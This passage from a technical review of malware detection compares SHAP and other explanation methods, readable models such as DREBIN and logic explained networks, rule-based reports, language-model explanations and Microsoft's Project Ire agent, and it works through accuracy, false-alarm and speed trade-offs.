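| Features known | Score under conditional SHAP | Score under interventional SHAP |
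|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Entropy | 90 | 90 |
| Copy | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

Under conditional SHAP, knowing the copy is equivalent to knowing the entropy. Whichever comes first adds 80 points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 40 points.

With m − 1 copies, there are m interchangeable features. Each comes first in 1/m of the orders, so its credit is

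φ = (score − average score) / m

With four copies, m is 5 and the entropy feature keeps only 16 of its 80 points, although the detector hasn't changed.

Interventional SHAP gives all 80 points to the entropy feature and none to the copy, which is correct if an engineer wants to know which feature the detector used. Mohseni and colleagues cite earlier researchers who described this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

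Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the detector ignores, even if that feature isn't an exact copy of one it uses. Suppose the detector ignores a feature R, but files with the same value of R as the file being explained score 60 on average. Conditional SHAP gives R half the difference between 60 and the overall average of 10, which is 25 points, and entropy gets the other 55. In another collection, files with that value of R might score only 4 on average. R would then get −3 points and would seem to make the same file safer.

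### The test on EMBER-2018

Mohseni and colleagues tested the formula with boosted trees from two libraries, LightGBM and XGBoost. With LightGBM, they added an exact copy of each of 20 features. The total credit of the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a fractional loss of 0.495, compared with the 0.50 that the formula predicts for m = 2. The copies received 2.262. The detector was as accurate as before.

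The results fitted the formula less well as the number of copies rose to as many as 100. The predicted loss rises towards 100%, but LightGBM's original features lost between 40% and 50% of their credit. XGBoost's lost 37.9% on average, with a median of 28.9%. Some of XGBoost's feature groups lost more than 80%, and others occasionally gained credit.

Mohseni and colleagues attribute these departures to the way each library chooses among identical features when it builds its trees. This suggests that they trained the trees on data that already contained the copies, although they describe the detectors as fixed. If so, the trees may have used the copies, in which case SHAP was right to credit them. TreeSHAP, the usual method for such models, gives no credit to a feature that no tree tests. The experiment therefore shows that duplicated features make explanations harder to interpret, but it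 is weak evidence that SHAP credits features the model does not use. That claim rests on the proof, which applies to exact conditional SHAP.

### Whether grouping features or stating the background helps

Adding up the credit of related features restores the lost credit. In the toy example, entropy and its copies together always get 80 points. Treating each group as a single feature also takes less computation. The original EMBER features form eight groups, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 subsets. With 100 background files, exact values take 25,600 classifier runs, compared with 684,800 for KernelSHAP's estimate on 2,400 separate features.

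The drawback of grouping features is a vaguer explanation. An analyst can look up a suspicious import, but can do little with an explanation that only names "strings" as raising the score. The EMBER groups also depend on each other, so an engineer would have to merge several of them to remove most of that dependence, which would make the explanation even vaguer.

Stating which background files were used lets others reproduce the SHAP values and see what the file is being compared with. If an installer is compared with all Windows programs, its values may mostly show that it is an installer. Comparing it with other installers shows why it looks more suspicious than they do. A background of similar files should also produce fewer impossible combinations of features. But someone has to choose those files, and using more of them takes longer. Conditional SHAP requires an estimate of how thousands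 of features vary together, and that estimate can be wrong.

Mohseni and colleagues accept SHAP as a limited diagnostic if its users state the data distribution and check the results against expert knowledge. For example, an engineer who saw a copyright notice among the top features of Holt and Raff's first detector would have had good reason to investigate, whatever the notice's exact contribution. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which detects malware in snapshots of a computer's memory, treats an unstable explanation as a warning sign and handles such a file differently from one with a confident verdict and a stable explanation. It does not claim that SHAP proves what makes a program malicious.

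*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes checking attributions against known behaviours. The system would translate a file's top features into a list of attack techniques and compare it with the list capa produces for the same file. The agreement score is twice the number of shared techniques divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the features suggest three techniques, capa lists five and two appear in both, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Alharbi and Syed have published a test plan but no results, and they caution that a high score would make an explanation plausible but would not show that the verdict is correct.

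### Which explanation methods are most faithful

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six methods on four neural networks. Two detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA (which was designed for security) use only a network's inputs and scores. The other three methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use its internal calculations. LRP passes the score back through the network while keeping the total constant.

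Warnecke and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the features that each method ranked highest and recording how quickly the network's score fell. A fast fall means the method had found features the network relied on. They measured stability by explaining the same inputs three times and comparing the lists of top features. The table shows averages over the four networks, with times measured on an ordinary server processor.

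| Method | Score remaining during removal (lower is better) | Overlap between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Plain gradients | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.29 | 176 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.82 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

Using more computation did not reliably produce a better explanation. KernelSHAP took about 16 times as long as integrated gradients, not counting the time to run the network on the altered copies, yet removing the features it ranked highest affected the score least. Integrated gradients improved on plain gradients by using about 60 times as much computation, but LRP was almost as faithful as integrated gradients in a small fraction of the time.

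KernelSHAP, LIME and LEMNA produce different explanations on repeated runs because they choose their altered copies of the input at random. TreeSHAP doesn't sample in this way, so these results provide little evidence about explanations of boosted trees. The faithfulness test shares a weakness with interventional SHAP, because removing features can produce inputs unlike any real file.

The three sampling methods sometimes produced no useful explanation. They work only if some altered copies receive the opposite verdict, and Warnecke and colleagues found that about 5% could be enough. For one Android detector, only 31% of harmless apps had that many. Removing a suspicious feature can make malware look harmless, but removing a feature from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. An analyst who wants to know why the detector judged an app harmless may therefore get no useful explanation.

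Despite these problems, the explanations exposed shortcuts in all four systems. The PDF detector relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of malicious documents and about 6% of harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible clue, though an attacker could avoid using it. The detector also used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with security.

Later comparisons also found weaknesses. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations for malware prediction, unusual system logs and manipulated images. Most methods were inconsistent and had low faithfulness, and attackers could manipulate them. *False Sense of Security* (2023) tested whether explanations for classifiers that recognise malware-generated domain names stayed similar after retraining. Integrated gradients was the most faithful method when tested by removing features,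 but it was only moderately stable across retrained models. A version of LRP and a related method were the most stable. A vendor that updates its detector often might accept slightly less faithfulness so that analysts don't see a new set of reasons after every update.

Outside auditors have fewer options because they often can't see a model's internals. Warnecke and colleagues trained a substitute network on the original's verdicts and explained the substitute with LRP. The substitute's top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% for the Android detector and 55% for the PDF detector. They also describe other researchers' attack on LIME and SHAP, which exploits the unrealistic copies of an input file that these methods create. A dishonest vendor could recognise the copies and send them to a different, harmless-looking model, so the auditor would receive an explanation of the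 wrong model.

### What analysts say they need

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, recruited in 2021 and 2022, about machine-learning tools and possible explanations of their output. Fifteen thought that highlighting important features would help, and 16 wanted to see similar past cases. Ten would use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine to understand the attack.

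Feature attribution mainly serves the first purpose. For the second, participants asked for the malware's capabilities, the likely damage, the addresses to block and a timeline connecting the alert to other events. One wanted to see similar cases only from roughly the past three or four months, because attackers change their campaigns. Some worried that explanations would create more work, or that a wrong one could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Most participants considered the tools' accuracy, especially the number of false alarms, a key obstacle to adopting them, and explanations alone would not have solved that problem.

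Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 security staff and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?*. Analysts looked first for a short summary, known signs of an attack and the next step. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores during an alert, and one said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". Senior analysts who hunt for hidden threats did want details of the model.

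The interviews suggest that a short explanation increases trust but too much detail reduces it. Greater trust is useful only when the verdict is correct. Participants were willing to accept less accurate predictions if the explanations seemed relevant and supported by evidence, so a convincing explanation could make a mistake harder to catch.

### Whether explanations speed up or improve triage

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Each person judged four alerts with each kind.

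| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Decisions were correct 17 percentage points more often with the combined version than with the confidence display, and took less than a second longer. Decisions were fastest with written reasons, but novices sometimes accepted these uncritically. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much explanations help overall. The alerts came from network and system events, and someone checking a suspicious program would need different evidence.

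Other trials also fail to isolate the effect of explanations. In a small pilot, Rastogi and colleagues reduced average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes by matching the amount of detail to the analyst's role, but both groups had explanations. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to examine and shows SHAP evidence for and against each possible verdict. Thirteen people who were not security analysts became 21.1% more accurate and took 24% less time on network alerts, but the suggestions may have produced most of that gain. Even *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), an experiment with 167 analysts, gave one group both verdicts and brief reasons, so it can't separate the benefits of the two.

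Evidence from working security teams is less encouraging. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use of a deployed explanation tool, and their accuracy did not improve. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, lists the most persistent barriers as poor integration with other tools, formats that don't match analysts' concepts, and slow performance during live investigations.

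Faster computation would remove only the last of these. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, interviewed 12 professionals and found that explanations shift mental work instead of removing it, because analysts have to read and verify them. In Rajhans's experiment, participants spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting what would change the verdict, more than 2,000 times as long as TreeSHAP needed for a single explanation of Tolay's XGBoost model. For boosted trees, an explanation is therefore likely to take far longer for an analyst to inspect than for a processor to compute.

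Explanations seem most useful to analysts when they point to something analysts can check. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) tested explanations that link a code scanner's warnings to the relevant lines of a program. In 24 interviews, some participants felt more confident after following the links, but ratings of trust in the verdict did not rise overall. The links mainly helped people find and understand the problem.

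## Readable models, rule-based reports and language models

Post-hoc explanations can be slow to compute, and even the fast ones can mislead. A vendor can avoid these problems by choosing a classifier that people can read directly. Alternatively, it can keep an unreadable classifier and add a separate report about the file, generated by fixed rules or a language model. Readable classifiers and fixed rules add almost nothing to the running time, but a readable classifier may catch less malware, and a rule-based report doesn't explain the verdict. Language models need far more computing and sometimes generate false statements.

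### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision has serious consequences, developers should build a model that people can read instead of explaining one they can't.

Part of the argument is that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful to the original model. Many are simpler models that imitate it. A completely faithful imitation would make the original unnecessary, and any other imitation gives some wrong explanations, which the user can't distinguish from the right ones. An imitation can also match the original's predictions while using different information. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could make nearly the same predictions from race, and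 would wrongly suggest that the original used race too.

This objection applies most directly to LIME, which fits a simple model around each file. TreeSHAP computes its values from the trees themselves rather than from a simpler model, but a list of those values doesn't show how the trees combine the features.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. If the data consists of meaningful features and developers prepare it well, simple classifiers often do about as well as boosted trees or neural networks. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them. In criminal justice, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that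 uses more than 130 factors.

Malware data contains errors of this kind too, such as the copyright notice that misled Holt and Raff's first detector. But a difference of 1% matters more in malware detection than in many other fields, because that many extra false alarms would be unacceptable in a product. Rudin's claim therefore needs testing at a fixed, low false positive rate.

### DREBIN, a linear model for phones

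A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an early detector of this kind for Android phones. DREBIN reads an app's manifest, a file that declares what the app needs, and disassembles its code. It collects permissions, function calls, network addresses and other names. The training apps contained about 545,000 different names, and each became a feature that is either present or absent.

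A support vector machine, a method that looks for the widest gap between two groups, learned the weights on a separate computer. The phone then only has to calculate

score = sum of the weights of the features present in the app

and compare the result with a threshold. Features that the app lacks contribute nothing, so the phone can ignore most of the 545,000.

The largest contributions in one malware family, FakeInstaller, show how this works. Its members secretly send text messages to expensive numbers.

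| Feature | Average contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Calls a function named sendSMS | 1.12 |
| Asks for permission to send text messages | 0.84 |
| Uses the phone hardware | 0.57 |
| Calls a function named sendTextMessage | 0.52 |
| Asks for permission to read the phone's state | 0.50 |

DREBIN keeps the largest weights while it adds up the score, then inserts the names of the corresponding features into prepared sentences such as "App uses hardware feature camera." The explanation needs almost no extra computing, and it is faithful because the same weights produced the score.

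In tests on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps, DREBIN detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Checking an app took an average of 10 seconds on phones of the time and 0.75 seconds on a desktop computer. The downloaded model took up about 280 kilobytes.

The antivirus products in the same tests flagged at most 0.3% of harmless apps. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues considered a 1% false-positive rate acceptable because the average US smartphone had about 40 apps, so there would be one false alarm for every two or three phones. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a company whose computers receive thousands of new files a day.

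### Whether a million weights are still readable

Rudin notes that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. DREBIN has too many weights for a person to read them all, though anyone can look up a single one.

Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, rebuilt the detector on four collections of apps and examined its weights. The detector used up to 1.49 million features. At least 89% of them were network addresses or developer-chosen names for parts of an app, which may mean nothing outside that app. When the researchers changed one such name in a malicious app, without affecting what the app did, DREBIN no longer detected the app. Because the weights are readable, both defenders and attackers can easily find this weakness.

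DREBIN's short explanations are accurate, but they can leave out most of the features that raised an app's score. The number of such features in a malicious app ranged from four to more than 100. If 100 features raise the score equally, the top five account for only 5% of the increase. Explanations also varied within malware families. Among 142 apps from the DroidKungFu family, 48 different features appeared in the top fives.

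A linear model can also divide credit between features that record nearly the same thing, as SHAP does. Three of the five FakeInstaller features concern sending text messages, so someone who looked only at the weight of sendTextMessage would underestimate how much sending texts matters to the verdict.

Most of the weights were unnecessary. Daoudi and colleagues ranked the features by how much information each gave about the verdict, added them one at a time until the F1 score was within 0.01 of the full model's, and then removed any that didn't help.

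| Apps from | All features | F1 score | Selected features | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2012 | 389,957 | 0.944 | 296 | 0.934 |
| 2017 | 1,486,191 | 0.928 | 241 | 0.918 |
| 2018 | 1,331,583 | 0.925 | 1,183 | 0.925 |
| 2019 | 1,230,854 | 0.979 | 73 | 0.972 |

Daoudi and colleagues seem to have selected the features on the same files they used for the final scores, so the scores for those features are probably somewhat too high. The 2019 collection was also unusually easy to classify, because one family made up 79% of its malware. A single feature, a function call that appeared in 98% of harmless apps and 17% of malicious ones, reached an F1 score of 0.795 on it.

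Still, an engineer could check 73 or even 300 weights one by one, so reducing the number of features makes a linear model much more readable with little loss of accuracy. The remaining features may not mean anything, though. In another experiment, Daoudi and colleagues looked for the smallest feature sets that still gave reasonable results. In three of the four collections, at least 60% of those features were developers' names or network addresses.

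### Single trees and rule sets

In a single decision tree, the path a file takes explains its verdict. In a tree 20 levels deep, that path has at most 20 tests, but the whole tree can have about a million leaves. A person can therefore read the reasons for one verdict but not the whole model. The boosted trees of Joyce and colleagues have at most 32,000 leaves in total (500 trees with up to 64 leaves each), but their verdicts are harder to follow because each one depends on the summed results of all 500 trees.

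The single tree in Tolay's network-traffic study raised about twice as many false alarms as boosted trees that caught the same share of attacks. A small tree can do much worse. Adobe's free classifier, a single tree with only seven features, flagged 53% of harmless files, and Anderson and Roth found that it also missed 8% of malware.

A rule set is another way of writing down a series of tests. Each condition compares a feature with a value, "and" joins the conditions in a rule, and "or" joins the rules. A toy rule set might flag a file if

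(its section entropy is above 7 and it has no signature) or (it imports WriteProcessMemory and has fewer than ten imports).

RIPPER, which dates from 1995, is a widely used algorithm for learning such rules. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) explains that RIPPER builds the rules step by step, removes conditions that don't help and keeps revising the set to reduce errors on files it wasn't trained on. The finished rules are the model, so a person who reads them knows exactly how it classifies files.

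Rules also make it easier to see how malware changes. Alharbi and Syed describe two studies that use rules this way. Kalný and colleagues trained decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 and compared the resulting rules for six malware families. If a condition in a rule changes between periods, an engineer can see which feature the malware's authors have altered. Jurečková and Jureček compared RIPPER's rules for original malware with its rules for artificially altered versions.

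### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine is a compromise between a linear model and boosted trees. A linear model can only multiply a feature by a fixed weight. An explainable boosting machine learns a curve for each feature instead:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Here x₁ is the value of the first feature and f₁ is its curve. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a study of multiple sclerosis, describes how training goes through the features in turn, adding small trees that each test one feature and make a slight correction. A feature's curve is the sum of its trees, and an engineer can plot it. The curve for entropy, for example, might be flat up to 6.5 and then rise steeply.

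Some evidence only counts in combination. In the earlier toy example, a file's score rose from 10 to 30 if it was packed and from 10 to 40 if it imported WriteProcessMemory, but a file with both scored 80. Separate curves would add 20 and 30 to the baseline and reach only 60. With an extra 20-point term for the pair, the model reproduces every score in the example, and a person can still read the model.

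A real detector's input makes this harder. With 2,400 features, there are 2,400 curves and almost 2.9 million possible pairs, so the model can include only a small fraction of the pairs. Many of the curves would also describe hashed slots instead of named functions. The medical results don't show how well such a model would detect malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Logic explained networks

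In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024), Anthony, Giannini and colleagues tried to combine a neural network's accuracy with readable rules. Their network takes true-or-false statements about a file as input, such as "has a signature". The software explains a verdict by joining the most important statements with "and". One explanation for a malicious file was that it had a section with high entropy, was not a library and contained no debugging data. A security expert found the examples sensible; this combination, for instance, suggests packed malware.

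The software describes the whole model by joining many of these file-level rules with "or". A description that includes all the common rules is the most accurate, but it is far too long to read. Anthony and colleagues therefore keep only rules that are rarely wrong when they call a file malicious, and adjust the cut-off until accuracy stops improving. The resulting rules were more accurate and more faithful to the model than rules chosen the standard way.

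The network still makes the decision, so these rules are closer to a post-hoc explanation than RIPPER's rules are. Anthony and colleagues measured how often the rules and the network gave the same verdict, but two models can agree on a verdict for different reasons, as Rudin's example about race shows. They also tested the rules only on networks with 5 to 30 features, whereas their most accurate network used 1,000, so it is unclear whether short rules could describe that network well.

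The table compares their networks with two opaque models on EMBER files. The opaque models' results come from *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (Connors and Sarkar, 2022).

| Model | Features | Accuracy | Malware caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic explained network | 10 | 80.1% | 84.8% | 24.5% |
| Logic explained network | 100 | 92.1% | 93.1% | 9.0% |
| Logic explained network | 1,000 | 92.3% | 91.2% | 6.5% |
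| Logic explained network | All | 87.0% | 85.7% | 11.8% |
| Boosted trees | All | 93.6% | 95.0% | 6.1% as published, 7.8% recalculated |
| Ordinary neural network | All | 95% | 94% | 4.8% |

The published false positive rate for the boosted trees doesn't fit their other results. If half of the test files were harmless, an accuracy of 93.6% and a catch rate of 95.0% imply a false positive rate of 7.8%.

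With ten statements, roughly as many as a person can keep in mind, the network flagged almost a quarter of harmless files as malware. Going from ten to 100 statements improved accuracy by 12 percentage points, but going from 100 to 1,000 hardly changed it. Using all the statements made the network worse, possibly because turning every measurement into true-or-false statements added noise.

### Testing Rudin's claim on malware

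In these results, the best logic explained network is 1.3 percentage points less accurate than boosted trees. Connors and Sarkar report 87.4% accuracy for logistic regression, a common linear model, which is about six points below the trees. Their support vector machine reached 54%, little better than chance. DREBIN used the same type of model successfully, so the poor result is probably due to how Connors and Sarkar prepared the data or trained the model.

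None of these comparisons fixes the false positive rate at a level that a product could use. On the original EMBER files, the boosted trees of Anderson and Roth caught 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate of 1% and about 93% at 0.1%. The best logic explained network flagged 6.5% of harmless files. At that rate, the organisation in the earlier example, which receives 9,990 harmless files a day, would get about 650 false alarms a day, compared with 10 at a rate of 0.1%.

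Engineers could raise the network's threshold, but Anthony and colleagues don't report how much malware it would then miss. The loss can be large. One version of an older system, which learns logical descriptions of malware, caught 72% of malware but flagged 28% of harmless files. A stricter version flagged only 3% of harmless files but caught 29% of malware. Those tests used only 5,000 files, so the system might have done better with more training data.

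Simple models have matched complex ones on some malware data. *Detecting new obfuscated malware variants* (Madamidola, Ngobigha and Ez-zizi, 2024) cites earlier results on a dataset of features from computer memory snapshots, where logistic regression was 99.97% accurate and boosted trees 99.94%. But nearly every model the paper lists for this dataset was at least 99% accurate, so the dataset is too easy to show how much accuracy a readable model might lose.

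Researchers use the word "interpretable" loosely. Madamidola and colleagues, for example, apply it to their own detector, a random forest whose verdicts they explain with SHAP. The detector takes up 340 kilobytes and classifies a file in 5.7 microseconds, presumably not counting the time to capture and analyse the memory. It needs only five features, but a list of them doesn't show how the forest combines them.

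The evidence on Windows programs therefore doesn't settle whether Rudin is right. The readable models were about one to six percentage points less accurate, but Rudin's claim applies to meaningful features, and many EMBER features are hashed slots or byte counts. A fairer test would train a small readable model and boosted trees on the same named features, then compare them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Until someone does this, a vendor that replaces boosted trees with a readable model risks detecting less malware at the threshold it uses, by an unknown amount.

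### Delphi Scanner's rule-based report

Delphi Scanner, which Brahimi and colleagues presented in September 2026, keeps an opaque classifier and adds a report about the file. The classifier, a small convolutional network, scores the list of functions the file imports. Separately, fixed rules compare the same list with groups of functions that malware often uses. The table shows four of the seven capabilities the rules cover.

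| Capability in the report | Imports that trigger it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting code into other programs | At least two of VirtualAllocEx, WriteProcessMemory, CreateRemoteThread and NtCreateThreadEx | Critical |
| Recording keystrokes | At least two of SetWindowsHookEx, GetAsyncKeyState and GetKeyboardState | Critical |
| Starting again through the registry | RegSetValueEx or RegCreateKeyEx | High |
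| Detecting analysis tools | At least one function such as IsDebuggerPresent | Medium |

The report takes almost no time, because the scanner has already extracted the list and each rule only looks up a few names.

The network takes up 1.53 megabytes and was 95.35% accurate on 38,073 test files. Its published false positive rate of 2.0% is wrong by the usual definition. It flagged 758 harmless files, and Brahimi and colleagues divided this number by all the test files. The test contained 19,037 harmless files, so the correct rate is

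758 / 19,037 ≈ 4.0%

The same mistake affects the published share of missed malware, which is 5.3% instead of 2.7%. The next table gives corrected rates for all five networks tested. GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks, which process the list in order and keep a running summary.

| Network | Accuracy | False positive rate | Malware missed | Time per file | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (chosen) | 95.35% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 0.56 ms | 1.53 MB |
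| GRU | 95.23% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 0.30 ms | 1.79 MB |
| Transformer | 95.04% | 4.3% | 5.6% | 1.39 ms | 1.60 MB |
| LSTM | 94.95% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.33 ms | 1.98 MB |
| Convolutional and LSTM | 94.82% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 0.89 ms | 1.72 MB |

In Brahimi and colleagues' measurements, both recurrent networks took less time than the convolutional network, although they write that the convolutional network is the fastest. The difference hardly matters, since reading and parsing the file takes up nearly all of the time. A false positive rate of 4% is a much bigger problem, because it would produce about 400 false alarms a day in the example organisation.

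The report doesn't describe what the network used to score a file. The network learned from up to 512 function names and their order, while the rules check a short list that Brahimi and colleagues wrote by hand. A file could therefore get a high score because of functions that appear in none of the rules, or trigger several rules and still get a low score. In one of their examples, the installer for the Chrome browser, the report listed possible packing and functions that can detect analysis tools, but the network scored the file 41%, below the 50% threshold, and so classified it as harmless.

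Imports are also limited as evidence, because they show only what a program might do, and harmless programs often have good reasons to do the same things. Many ordinary installers write to the registry, for example, yet in that example a single function for doing so is enough to trigger a "high" warning.

Packing creates the opposite problem, because it hides most of a program's imports. The network still caught 92% of a small set of malware packed with UPX, compared with 97% of the same malware after unpacking. But the rules depend on specific names, so even when the network correctly flags a packed file, the report may give an analyst little evidence beyond a warning about packing.

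Whether the report helps analysts is still unknown. Brahimi and colleagues illustrate it with two files and leave a study of its effect on triage for later.

Alharbi and Syed propose a way to connect such evidence to the verdict. Two people would independently decide which behaviours each feature suggests, and the system would check whether the features behind a high score match the behaviours already recorded for that file. If a file's top features don't clearly suggest any behaviour, the system would report this instead of giving a score. They also plan to repeat the comparison with the links between features and behaviours shuffled at random, to measure how much agreement arises by chance.

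### Language models that put a verdict into words

A list of SHAP values is hard for most people to read, so some researchers have trained language models to turn it into sentences. Gravereaux and Islam (2025), in *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation*, did this for boosted trees that use EMBER features. They trained TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 1,000 example explanations that they had produced from SHAP values. For each file, they computed SHAP values, combined them into nine groups and gave the five most important groups to TinyLlama, which wrote an explanation.

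One study compared two ways to train TinyLlama: updating all of its parameters, and low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. The study tested five adapter sizes on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Share of parameters trained | Training time | Size of the saved file |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15% | 59 minutes | 48 MB |
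| 6.44% | 61 minutes | 289 MB |
| 15.5% | 73 minutes | 770 MB |
| 26.85% | 145 minutes | 1,540 MB |
| 39.11% | 364 minutes | 2,695 MB |
| 100% | 384 minutes | 4,196 MB |

Gravereaux and Islam recommend the 15.5% adapter when computing is limited, because it cut training time by 81% and file size by 82%. Some of the time saving is due to the small graphics card, because the two slowest versions fit in its memory only with a technique that recomputes intermediate results, which roughly doubles the work.

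An adapter works only with the original TinyLlama, so an endpoint needs both, and the smaller adapter file doesn't make the installed detector smaller. If all parameters take the same number of bytes, the original model plus an adapter is larger than the fully trained model. Adapters do save space for a vendor that sends frequent updates, since each update can consist of the adapter alone.

The study doesn't report the time per explanation, but it can be roughly estimated. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally reads all its parameters for each one. TinyLlama's parameters take up about 2.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. A laptop that reads 50 gigabytes from memory per second would therefore produce at most 23 tokens per second, and an explanation of 200 tokens would take about 9 seconds. TreeSHAP, which has to run first, took 3.3 milliseconds for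 Tolay's XGBoost model.

Gravereaux and Islam measured the quality of the text by comparing it with reference explanations based on SHAP. BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for shared word sequences, was 0.017 for the fully trained model and 0.016 for the 15.5% adapter. Their scores for similarity of meaning were 0.75 and 0.65, respectively. The low BLEU scores may partly reflect different wording, since there are many correct ways to explain the same verdict.

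None of these measures checks whether the statements are true. "Raised the score" and "lowered the score" differ by one word, so a sentence that reverses the direction can still closely resemble the reference. One published explanation contains roughly this kind of error. It lists a header feature among those that raised a file's score, then describes the same feature as a possible sign of clean content. The reference text isn't a reliable standard either, because SHAP values can mislead.

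The language model receives the five groups and their effects and puts them into sentences. Simpler software could do this better. DREBIN did much the same in 2014 with prepared sentences, which take almost no time to produce and can't report a feature's effect as its opposite. A language model is more useful when it can add something beyond the groups and their effects, such as an answer to an analyst's question or evidence from the program's code.

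### Agents that investigate a program

An analysis agent is a language model that can use other software and choose what to examine next. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes one that works much like a human analyst. The agent runs analysis tools, including decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into something like its source code. It uses the tools' output to classify the program as malicious or benign.

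Microsoft reports that its Project Ire AI agent caught 83% of the malicious files in public collections of Windows drivers, and that 98% of the files it flagged as malicious really were. The agent also flagged about 2% of harmless files, according to SC Media's *Malware detectable by Microsoft's new Project Ire AI agent*.

A second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify and that expert analysts would normally have had to examine. The agent caught only 26% of the malware, but 89% of its alarms were correct, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*. Even this detection rate would save the analysts some work.

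The agent's high share of correct alarms depends on the mix of files in the test. It flagged 4% of harmless files in the second test, which implies that slightly more than half of the files were malicious. If it examined every file in the example organisation, with 10 malicious files among 10,000, it would raise about 400 false alarms a day and catch two or three malicious files. Its results therefore support using it on files that are already suspicious. The results date from August 2025, and language models have improved considerably since then, so a newer agent would probably do better.

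Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a time or cost per file. It said it aimed to improve both speed and accuracy, and it planned to use the agent inside Defender. In November 2026 it released Perception, a system that coordinates AI agents for security teams (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*). Perception covers security operations in general, so it isn't clearly a successor to Project Ire.

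The agent records its reasoning at each step so that people can examine it later. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, the agent contradicted a human expert in several cases and turned out to be right. These few selected cases can't show how often its reasoning is sound. The published scores measure only its verdicts, and the agent can misread the code and still reach a correct verdict.

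The record does give analysts specific claims to check. If the agent reports that a function disables security software, an analyst can open that function and see whether it does. Checking every claim would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so analysts will probably do it only for the most important files.

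## Making a detector smaller or faster: features, compression and hardware

A vendor can also keep its current type of classifier and try to reduce the computing it needs. Several methods make a model's file much smaller, but most of them barely shorten the time a user waits, and some lengthen it.

### What a faster model can save

In Brahimi and colleagues' scanner, reading and parsing a file takes about 100 times as long as scoring it.

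| Change | Reading and parsing | Inference | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 ms | 0.5 ms | 50.5 ms | |
| Inference ten times as fast | 50 ms | 0.05 ms | 50.05 ms | 0.9% |
| Parsing twice as fast | 25 ms | 0.5 ms | 25.5 ms | 49.5% |

If inference takes a share p of the total time, making it k times as fast saves

p × (1 − 1/k)

The model takes about 1% of this scanner's running time, so even a model that took no time at all would save only 1%. MalConv needs no feature extraction, so its model takes close to 100% of the running time, and making it ten times faster would save about 90%. A faster model therefore helps byte-level networks far more than boosted trees, where feature extraction takes most of the time.

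### Dropping features

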